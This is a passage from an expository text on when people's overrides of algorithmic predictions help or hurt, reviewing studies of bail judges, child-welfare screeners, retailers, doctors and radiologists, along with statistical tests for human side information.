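| Bad | 1 of 20 | 19 of 80 (24%) | 20% |

The court's records contain the third column but not the second or the fourth. If an analyst evaluates the formula on the defendants it would have released and whose outcomes are known, the formula will always appear as good as the judge, because these are the same 80 people whom the judge released. The analyst attributes the results of each judge's overrides to the formula, so good overrides look less helpful than they are and bad ones look less harmful.

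It is also misleading to count the detained defendants as having caused no trouble because none appears in their files. This makes all 20 overrides look like mistakes, including the 12 that the good judge got right.

When a judge overrides the formula in the other direction, by releasing someone who would have been detained under it, we can observe what the defendant does next. These defendants may get into more trouble than those rated low-risk by the formula, but the judge could still have picked the safest members of a risky group. Checking this would require knowing how the rest of that group would have behaved if released, and the judge detained them.

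### Bail judges and their algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to deal with the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city between 2016 and 2020. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so it is reasonable to judge their decisions by how often either happens.

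The algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and previous convictions. It recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases. The judges overrode 54 per cent of those recommendations and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release. Because the algorithm recommended release much more often, the two kinds of override were about equally common, at roughly a tenth of all cases each.

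The solution relies on the court giving each defendant whichever judge is on duty. Judges working comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants, but some judges are much more lenient than others. In the invented example, if a fourth judge had received 100 similar defendants and released them all, her records would have supplied the missing 20 per cent.

The strictest judges released just over 70 per cent of defendants, and the most lenient more than 95 per cent. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. From this they estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have got into trouble if all had been released. They repeated this for defendants below different cut-offs on the algorithm's score to estimate how the algorithm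 would have done at any release rate.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, since a judge can have less trouble among the people released just by releasing fewer. In this comparison, a judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky but uses a different cutoff for release will do as well as the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. On average, the rate of trouble among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. The journal version of the study, published in 2025, has the same main result.

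The 69 per cent figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The overall figures are consistent with it, since 15.9 per cent of the people the judges released got into trouble, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent for everyone. If those figures are exact, the judges were detaining people who were, on average, safer than the ones they released. But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one point, so the judges may have done slightly better than chance.

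The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure. It held when Angelova and colleagues used a curve instead of a straight line, when they counted only new arrests or only missed court dates, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. In one check, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone beyond that point. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. If they had not also used the way the court assigned cases, such assumptions would have allowed any share from 0 to 98 per cent.

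Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and with a standard error of six points, hardly any of them may truly have beaten the algorithm. There is better evidence that the judges differed from one another, because their differences persisted over time more than luck alone would explain. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's predicted result from the first half was one point worse than another's, that judge did about 0.7 points worse on average in the second half.

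### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues called judges "low-skill" if they were at least 90 per cent likely to be doing worse than the algorithm, and called the rest "high-skill". At the same release rates, defendants released by the high-skill group got into trouble 1.5 percentage points less often than those the algorithm would have released, and defendants released by the low-skill group did so 3.5 points more often. Some of that gap arises because the researchers used the judges' results to form the groups.

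The judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, but they differed in how they used other information. In this court, that information was mostly printed on the same report as the score. It did not come from long conversations with defendants, because judges generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

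Low-skill judges were less likely than other judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted trouble well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to someone's safety, even though these factors did predict trouble. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

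Low-skill and high-skill judges differed most strikingly after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, the low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the high-skill judges' rate showed no clear change. The crime was as certain and memorable as a broken leg, but it had almost no bearing on the other defendants.

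A judge's years of service were unrelated to performance, as were gender, political party and having a law degree. The only clear difference was that former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group. With 62 judges and several characteristics tested, that result could be a coincidence.

Judges also override recommendations, or avoid overriding them, for reasons unrelated to what they know about the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct among released defendants hardly changed. The judges had presumably not learned anything new about the defendants during that time.

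Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Her results fit the idea that recommendations change how much blame judges risk, since a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. A judge may therefore follow a recommendation without agreeing with its assessment of the defendant, and an override may reflect how much blame the judge is willing to risk.

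### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study whether people notice when a model is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They hear what the caller says and can look up hundreds of facts about the family. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that condenses these facts into a score from 1 to 20, which reflects how likely a child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

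Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The county discovered this only after using the tool for some time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to change whether an investigation was mandatory.

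Workers were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but presumably the score did not fit what they had heard or read about the family.

Selective labels do not affect this comparison, because the standard is the corrected score. De-Arteaga and colleagues could see whether workers resisted the wrong scores without knowing what would have happened to children whom nobody investigated. The comparison shows that the workers could partly make up for a faulty tool, but not that they would have improved on a working one.

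Some of the workers' advantage came from what the caller told them, which was true side information. Some also came from the family's records, which the tool was supposed to use but had failed to read because of a fault. Once the county fixed the fault, the tool would have had those records too, and that part of the workers' advantage would have disappeared.

People may notice some errors more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained clerical mistakes. The judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

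### Merchants, salespeople and doctors

A company can run a cleaner test than a court because it can randomly choose when to follow the model. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment by a retailer of replacement car parts. For the same product, some stores followed the tool's decision and others did not. The retailer could therefore measure its profit in both cases without estimating any missing outcomes.

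On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. But they increased it for products whose sales were still growing, and reduced it for products that were established or in decline. This may be because a tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new product, while a merchant may know why demand is about to rise. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales record probably already reflects most of what the merchant knows. The retailer could make more profit by allowing overrides only for growing products than by allowing or forbidding all of them.

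Some overrides succeed because the default is poor. In a study of a lender, local sales staff who could depart from the company's list prices increased profits by 8.9 to 11.3 per cent. According to Columbia Business School, the company could have increased its profits by up to a further 27 per cent if it had used the information behind its list prices to set a separate price for each market. That figure comes from a calculation rather than a trial, but it suggests that the sales staff were partly correcting for the company's failure to use information it already had, as the hotline workers were.

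The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Abaluck and others of doctors who departed from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most departures were not justified by any measurable difference in how patients respond to treatment, and many doctors did no better than chance. Some of these departures may still have been broken-leg cases, because a doctor may know something about a patient that the researchers' data do not include. A 2022 study by Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients. They may know when a guideline does not apply to them, or they may trust themselves too much.

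A 2018 study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who more often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees. Selective labels are a problem here too, because a company never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

### When an override is more likely to help

The number of overrides is a poor guide to their quality. Officers in Quebec overrode about 4 per cent of scores and those in Ontario about 15 per cent, but no one has tested whether the Quebec overrides were any better. Among the bail judges, the high-skill and low-skill groups overrode the algorithm equally often, so the same limit on overrides for everyone would restrict both groups equally. Such a limit would help if most people's overrides are harmful, but it would also prevent some good ones. Allowing more freedom to people with a good record is more promising, if that record can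 be measured. Most estimates for individual bail judges were too imprecise for this, even with an average of about 600 cases each.

Overrides succeeded most clearly where the model had an identifiable weakness. The hotline tool had misread its inputs, and the retailer's tool probably had too little history for its newest products. In both cases, someone could have said beforehand what the model was missing, without claiming to be a better judge of families or car parts in general. The offender questionnaires also have an obvious gap, since they predict reoffending of any kind rather than violent or sexual offences in particular. But officers responded by changing the general score, which then predicted general reoffending less well. A separate forecast of violent offences would have avoided mixing the two predictions.

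The direction of an override matters because decision-makers face different consequences for the two kinds of mistake. If an officer leaves a man in the low-risk category and the man commits a violent crime, the file will show it, but if the officer raises the man's category without good reason, the man will have more appointments to keep and nobody will know that they were unnecessary. This could explain why Canadian officers mostly raised risk levels, though so could a sincere belief that a violent crime is far worse than a few wasted appointments. Someone who holds that belief needs less evidence to justify a cautious override, as the earlier break-even calculation showed. Excessive caution does not fully explain bad overrides, however, because the bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often in both directions and most of them still did worse than it did.

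Selective labels also make it hard for people to learn from experience. A judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether he would have come back to court. If she releases him and he commits a crime, the new case will generally go to a different judge. That may be why experienced judges did no better than new ones. But better feedback alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Merchants can look up how well a product sold, and their overrides still lost money on average.

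Records of overrides usually don't give the reasons for them. The bail reports are a partial exception. Before a case reached the judge, a pretrial services officer could, in certain situations and with a supervisor's approval, recommend overriding the algorithm and list aggravating factors supporting the recommendation. Officers recommended an override in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The factors they listed were side information that the judge could read in the report. They helped predict which defendants would get into trouble, but the low-skill judges gave them too little weight.

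## Testing whether people know something the model does not

Researchers could study the aggravating factors in the bail cases because officers had written them down. Most side information leaves no such record. But if a doctor's predictions draw on information that a model lacks, they should be related to the outcomes in a way that the model's features cannot explain. Researchers can test for that relation without knowing what the information was.

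### What the features leave unexplained

Psychologists have used lens model analysis since the 1960s to look for things people know that a model does not. They collect a judge's predictions for many cases, along with each case's features and outcome. They then fit one weighted sum of the features to the predictions, to imitate the judge, and another to the outcomes, to get an ordinary statistical formula.

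The part of the judge's predictions that the weighted sum cannot reproduce is partly noise and partly consistent. Researchers can separate the two by showing the judge some cases twice, since only the consistent part will recur. In a study by Levi, for example, nine nuclear medicine physicians judged 280 patient profiles, with 60 repeats.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give the equation that connects these parts to the judge's accuracy:

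r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_s²) × √(1 − R_e²).

Here r_a is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes. R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum fitted to them, and measures how predictable the outcomes are from the features. R_s is the same for the judge's predictions, and is 1 for a judge who applies a weighted sum with perfect consistency. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, so it is above zero if the judge's predictions tend to depart from their weighted sum in the same direction as the outcomes depart from theirs.

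Suppose R_e is .6, R_s is .8 and G is .9. If C is zero, the judge's accuracy is .9 × .6 × .8 = .432. The weighted sum that imitates her would do better, at .9 × .6 = .54, because it has none of her noise. If C is .3, her leftovers add .3 × .6 × .8 = .144. Her accuracy is then .576, which is higher than the weighted sum's .54, so replacing her with it would lose information.

Dawes and colleagues reported in 1993 that the steady remainder is unrelated to outcomes, which means that C is usually close to zero. They thought this explained why clinicians who adjust a formula's prediction fail to improve it.

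The finding has exceptions. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a study by Grebstein in which ten clinicians estimated people's IQs from ten scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. Their estimates correlated with the IQ test results more closely than their own weighted sums did, by .14 to .17. By the equation, this can happen only if C is positive. Five students had a similar advantage, .19, so clinical experience was not the reason. All these figures are imprecise because there were only 30 profiles.

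A C of zero is also weak evidence about broken-leg cases, because many of the judges in these studies worked from paper profiles and had almost no other information.

A positive C is ambiguous too. Suppose a drug harms only patients who are both old and diabetic, and a doctor takes this into account. A weighted sum of age and diabetes cannot reproduce her predictions exactly, so the remainder will include some of her skill. But the model has both facts, and a more flexible formula could use them as she does.

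### Swapping predictions between matched cases

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing cases with the same features. If two patients are identical on every feature, no model that uses only those features can tell them apart. A doctor who regularly predicts correctly which patient in such pairs will do worse must be using information beyond those features.

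The test's hypothesis is that the doctor's prediction Ŷ adds no information about the outcome Y beyond the features X. That is, among patients with the same X, her prediction is unrelated to the outcome (Y ⊥ Ŷ | X). If this is true, swapping her predictions for two such patients should be as likely to reduce her error as to increase it.

In the following invented example, a nurse predicts how many days each of 12 patients will stay in hospital. The researchers put the patients into six pairs, and the two patients in each pair have the same features.

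| Pair | Actual stays | Nurse's predictions | Squared error | Squared error after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 9 | 4 and 8 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 and 2 | 6 and 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 and 10 | 5 and 7 | 10 | 34 |
| 4 | 8 and 3 | 7 and 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 and 5 | 4 and 6 | 5 | 1 |

The nurse's total squared error is 28. The researchers toss a coin for each pair and swap the two predictions if it lands heads. Swapping the predictions in pairs 1, 4 and 6, for example, raises the total to 92. The researchers make 19 randomly swapped versions of the data this way and compare each total with 28.

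Suppose all 19 are higher. If the nurse knew nothing beyond the features, each of the 20 assignments would be equally likely to come first, so the real one would have a 1 in 20 chance. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this good by luck, is therefore .05. With 1,000 random versions, it could be as low as about .001. Another coin toss settles any ties.

The nurse got pair 6 the wrong way round, so the test doesn't require her to be right every time. Her predictions don't have to be accurate either. If each of them had been ten days higher, her total error would be much larger, but each swap would change it by the same amount as before, so the p-value would be the same. A simple model could easily predict better than this nurse and still benefit from her predictions.

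Real patients are rarely identical, so the researchers often have to match patients who are only similar. This can produce a false positive, in which the nurse appears to know something the model does not. If the researchers pair a 40-year-old with a 60-year-old, and the nurse expects older patients to stay longer, her predictions will be more accurate than the swapped ones even though age is one of the model's features.

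Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how much imperfect matching can raise the rate of false alarms. The limit depends on how far the fair odds of a swap differ from 50:50. If the odds are 51:49 in every pair, the limit rises by about 10 percentage points with ten pairs and by 63 points with 100 pairs, which makes the guarantee almost useless at 100 pairs. More pairs make it easier to detect real information, but researchers must then accept worse matches. The method therefore works badly with images or long lists of features, where no two cases are closely alike.

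The test also needs more than one broken-leg case. In the earlier cinema example, ten of 1,000 people with the same score were immobilised. Suppose somebody hears about all ten, and correctly predicts that they will stay at home and that everyone else will go. A pair counts in her favour if it contains one immobilised person and one person who went. With only one such pair, the coin leaves the predictions unchanged half the time, so the result means nothing. The test therefore cannot confirm that the sociologist was right about Professor X alone. With five pairs, the coin leaves all the predictions unchanged only once in 32 times. At ten immobilised people in 1,000, the researchers would need around 550 people to expect five such pairs.

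### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied their test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. They compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure, pulse and fainting. According to guidelines, patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home.

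The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and then return to hospital within 30 days. About 42 per cent of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Rule | Admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
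| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The guideline rule caught almost as many serious cases as the doctors did and admitted fewer of the others. A hospital might decide from these figures that it didn't need the doctors' judgment.

The swap test gave a reason for caution because it suggested that the doctors used information the score lacked. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine inputs to the score. Because decisions and outcomes were both yes-or-no, swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair could change the number of errors only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes. That was true of 44 pairs. In 42 of them, the doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome and sent the other home (p < .001). The result was similar when the researchers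 matched patients on the total score instead. The doctors had then admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 36 pairs and the other patient in 3.

The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. Or they may have used the exact values of haemoglobin and other measurements, which the score groups into broad bands. Two patients in the same band may have noticeably different results, so the doctors' "side information" could have come from the laboratory record.

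The way outcomes were recorded is a more serious problem. An admitted patient was recorded as having a bad outcome if a specialist treated the bleeding, but a patient sent home with the same bleeding was recorded as having one only if he died or came back to the same hospital group. If some bleeding stops without treatment, admitted patients will have more recorded bad outcomes even if doctors choose whom to admit at random. Alur and colleagues argue that selective labels are much less of a problem here, because a different doctor usually decided on the treatment and the researchers could see most readmissions. That helps, but the specialist still saw only the patients whom the emergency doctor had admitted. Alur and colleagues accept that their test does not account for predictions that affect the outcome.

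### Cases that a set of models cannot tell apart

Exact matches are impossible with X-rays, so *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses a looser definition of sameness. It takes a set of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and looks for groups of cases within which no model in the set predicts the outcome to any useful extent. The cases in a group may look quite different from one another. Formally, the covariance between every model's prediction and the outcome must be close to zero within the group.

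The researchers then check whether a person's predictions are related to the outcome within the group. If so, they fit a simple formula that turns the person's prediction into a probability. Alur and colleagues prove that the formula's squared error is lower than that of every model in the set by at least four times the square of the covariance between the person's prediction and the outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

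Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, and a doctor diagnoses it in half of them and is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever answer she gives. The covariance between her diagnosis and the disease is .35 − .50 × .50 = .10, so using her opinion must reduce the squared error by at least 4 × .10² = .04. The models' best prediction is a probability of .50 for everyone, which gives an error of .25. With the doctor's opinion, the probabilities become .70 and .30, and the error falls to .21. The earlier formula for the value of side information gives the same gain.

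Alur and colleagues tried the method on the task of detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 chest X-rays. They used eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. Eight radiologists had read the images. The majority view of five served as the correct answer, and the other three were compared with the models. Over all 500 images, the radiologists and the models did about equally well.

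All eight models predicted a collapsed lung for 148 patients (29.6 per cent). The published percentages give the following counts.

| | Collapsed lungs detected (of 106) | Others correctly cleared (of 42) | Total correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists did better in this group. They measured performance with a type of correlation that is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer, as the models do here, so a radiologist with any relevant information would beat the models on it. Two radiologists each diagnosed one more patient correctly than the models did, and the third diagnosed nine fewer. A hospital that simply let radiologists overrule the models for these patients would gain almost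 nothing.

The radiologists' opinions were still informative. Of the 35 patients Radiologist 1 cleared, 17 (49 per cent) had a collapsed lung, compared with 79 per cent of the 113 he or she did not clear. That difference could help a doctor decide who needs another scan, although the models had put all 148 in the same category.

The radiologists had only the X-ray, as the models did, so none of this came from outside the image. They must have seen something in it that the models missed. Alur and colleagues expect doctors who can also examine the patient to add more. But the answers counted as correct came from five other radiologists reading the same images, so some of the apparent skill may be a way of reading X-rays that both groups share.

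In a second test, people guessed from photographs whether each group pictured had solved an escape-room puzzle. The models received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and the mix of ages. The best model was right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best group of human guessers. But among photographs that the model had scored alike, the human guesses were still related to the outcome. The guessers may have noticed facial expressions or posture, but we can't tell from this result.

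The meaning of a positive result depends on the set of models. If the set is small, a person may only be combining the features in a way that those models cannot. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* suggests that researchers could choose a set broad enough to include any rule that a human mind could plausibly apply. A person who still added something would have to know a fact from outside the data. Finding the right groups for such a broad set may be very difficult.

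### Measuring what the information is worth

A p-value shows how hard it is to explain a result by luck, but a very low one can come from a tiny amount of information and a great many cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure the amount. They ask how much better a perfectly rational decision-maker would do with an extra piece of information than without it. Their main measure is

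ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D),

which stands for agent-complementary information value. D is a set of decisions or predictions that are already available, V is the extra information, and R is the average payoff from the best possible use of whatever is in the brackets. To find out what a person adds to a model, D is the model's prediction and V is the person's. Reversing them gives what the model adds to the person.

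Guo and colleagues use the example of taking an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting wet and 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. With only the model, it is best to leave the umbrella at home, which loses an average of 30 points a day. Now suppose a neighbour who looks at the sky every morning predicts rain on 40 of the days. It rains on 24 of those 40 and on six of the other 60. Taking the umbrella only when she predicts rain loses an average of (16 × 50 + 6 × 100) / 100 = 14 points a day, so her predictions reduce the average loss by 16 points a day.

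The value of her predictions depends on the decision, as did the value of knowing that someone lives near a cinema. If it had rained on 13 of her 40 days and 17 of the other 60, the chance of rain in both groups would have been below the one in three that makes an umbrella worth taking, so her predictions would have had zero value.

A related measure, the instance-level value, covers only cases where the information takes a particular form, such as days when the thermometer shows 21°C. It can identify the kinds of case where an extra opinion is worth having.

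Both measures require researchers to estimate the best possible use of the information from past cases. When the information is complicated, a flexible method can find patterns that are there only by chance, so Guo and colleagues advise checking the estimates on cases that were not used to make them.

The researchers tested the measures with 421 Americans, recruited online, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants made a first estimate for each house from six features, then revised it after seeing a model's prediction. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so people could see the numbers but not know what they meant.

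Half of the design used a model with all six features, and the other half used a model with only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's data so that the two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent. The six-feature model could still add more to people's own estimates, with an information value of 4.61 percentage points of error, compared with 2.00 for the four-feature model.

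The explanation also varied by group. One group got none, and a second saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. A third saw the same information, with highlights on the features through which the model added most to what people had shown they knew in an earlier trial.

| Reduction in people's average error | Model with more to add | Model with less to add |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 6.24 points | 5.96 points |
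| Participants who saw the highlighting | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model with more to add helped people more. Over all participants, however, the difference was only 0.28 points, and it seems to have come entirely from the highlighting, which directed people's attention to what the model added. Without highlighting, that model reduced errors by about 5.9 points. If the groups were of similar size, the averages imply that the other model reduced them by about 6.3 points.

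The experiment is also the reverse of the broken-leg case, because the researchers gave the extra information to the model. A demonstration by Guo and colleagues with chest X-rays comes closer. They compared five models with radiologists' written reports, using two blood tests for heart problems as the correct answers. Every model lacked some information that the reports contained, and also added some that was missing from them. Because the correct answers did not come from other radiologists, a shared habit of reading X-rays cannot explain this result.

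### Decisions as a stand-in for what people know

In all these methods, a person's decision stands in for unobserved facts. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) state the reasoning in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They compare the best achievable result from the model's features alone with the best achievable result from the features and the human decisions together. If adding the decisions improves the result, the features leave out something relevant, and researchers should not treat the best result from the features alone as the limit of what anyone could achieve.

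A decision can be a poor summary of what a person knows, though. An emergency doctor may believe that one patient has a 10 per cent risk and another 60 per cent but admit both to be safe, so the records show two identical decisions. The doctors in the bleeding study admitted 86 per cent of patients, so much of what they knew may not appear in their decisions. Researchers would probably learn more by asking for a probability before the decision.

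When a test suggests that people know something the model does not, researchers can try to identify it by recording a fact that might explain the result and repeating the test. In the bleeding study, they could match patients on blood thinner use as well as the nine inputs. If the doctors' advantage disappeared, blood thinners would probably explain it, and the hospital could add them to the score. But matching on another fact leaves fewer pairs, so the advantage might disappear only because there is too little data to detect it.

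People can also have valuable information and use it badly. The nurse who overestimates every stay passes the swap test, and a formula could correct her predictions, but a ward that planned around her raw predictions would reserve beds for longer than patients needed them. People can also fail to use information they are given. Guo, Wu and colleagues analysed a study in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The model's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the available information value, and people's own judgments about 15 per cent. After people had seen the model's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30 per cent, less than half of what they would have had by copying the model.

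## Experiments that give people information withheld from the model

Researchers who study existing records have to infer what people knew when they made a decision, but experimenters can control what participants know. They can give participants a fact that the model lacks and see whether the participants' forecasts are better than the model's, or than those of people without the fact. Researchers have done this with house prices, chest X-rays and product demand. Participants usually saw the model's prediction too, so they had to decide how far to depart from it based on the extra information.

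### A photograph the model never saw

Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, asked people recruited online to estimate the prices of 15 houses in southern California. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on about 12,000 other houses, using five features: street, city, floor area, and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these features, and about half also saw an exterior photograph of each house. The researchers stressed that the model had no access to the photographs.

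For each house, participants first made their own estimate. They then saw the model's prediction, with a range showing how uncertain it was, and adjusted it as they thought best. The researchers recruited 120 people and dropped 19 who had entered impossible prices or were extreme outliers. That left 53 participants in the group without photographs and 48 in the group with them.

| Average error | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
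|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person adjusting the model's prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 |

With the photograph, person and model together were more accurate than either alone, and their error was about $15,000 (9 per cent) lower than the model's. Without it, people had the same facts as the model, and the combined error was only about $3,000 lower than the model's, a difference that could easily be chance.

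The photograph reduced people's errors by about $51,000 when they worked alone, but by only $12,000 when they also had the model's prediction. The information in the photograph probably overlapped partly with the model's data. For example, a smart street suggests an expensive neighbourhood, but the model's data already included the street and city.

Participants also wasted some of their advantage. In their longer 2025 article on the same participants, Hemmer and colleagues divide the $15,000 improvement into two parts. When a participant's own estimate was closer than the model's, moving towards it reduced the average error by $27,860. Other adjustments increased it by a net $12,789. Participants with photographs achieved 45 per cent of their inherent complementarity potential, the improvement available from always taking the better of the two estimates, compared with 34 per cent for those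 without photographs.

People may find it easier to realise this potential when they can tell that the model is wrong. In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues had people and a model classify the same 15 distorted images of things like dogs and aeroplanes. They compared two models that each got four images wrong. People made errors on 25 per cent of the images with an ordinary model, but on only 15 per cent with a model trained to do well on images that people find hard. With the second model, they realised 89 per cent of the inherent potential. People who can plainly see a dog have a good reason to ignore a model that classifies it as an aeroplane, but they rarely find such a clear reason to reject a predicted price in a photograph of a house.

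All participants in the house-price experiment valued the same 15 houses. The statistical tests therefore show that other people would probably beat the model on these houses too, but they are weaker evidence about other houses. The photographs also differ from the doctor's report about Professor X, because every house had a photograph and few of them can have been decisive. A current model that reads images could use the photographs too, which would remove at least part of the participants' advantage.

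### X-rays with and without the patient's history

Radiologists have a more realistic kind of side information in the patient's history, which the image does not show. A cloudy area on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the cause is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper revised in November 2025, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how much it helps to give people information that a model lacks. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system from a pool of 324 cases. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), the model's predictions,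 both or neither.

The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019, which is old for medical AI. It had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and used no other information about the patient. The researchers told the radiologists this and showed them 50 example cases with the model's predictions before they began.

For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities around the heart and the centre of the chest. The researchers treated the verdicts of five chest specialists at another hospital, working as a panel, as the correct answers. A radiologist's error was the difference between their probability and the panel's verdict, so a radiologist who gave 70 per cent when the panel found the condition had an error of .30. The average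 error was .22.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. But 33 radiologists in Vietnam diagnosed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the earlier predictions. Another 35 diagnosed 50 patients first without the model and then with it. These two groups show how radiologists changed their opinions of particular patients after seeing the model's predictions.

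| What the radiologists received | Distance from the model's prediction | Error against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions | 18.3% smaller | no clear change |
| The patient's history | no clear change | 4.0% smaller |

The history reduced the radiologists' average error of about .22 by 4 per cent, or only about .01. Even that may slightly overstate the benefit, because the panel also had the history, and radiologists who read the same notes may have agreed with the panel more often for that reason alone. The history's effect did not clearly depend on whether the radiologists also had the model's predictions.

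The result for the predictions is more surprising. The model had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. They did move their predictions towards the model's, which ought to help.

Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists were about as accurate as those who originally diagnosed these patients at Stanford, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Few of them dismissed the model, since only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

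Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the model gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. They also improved the forecasts of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. If people use extra information correctly, it should not make their forecasts worse on average in any of these groups. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two mistakes.

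### Counting the same X-ray twice

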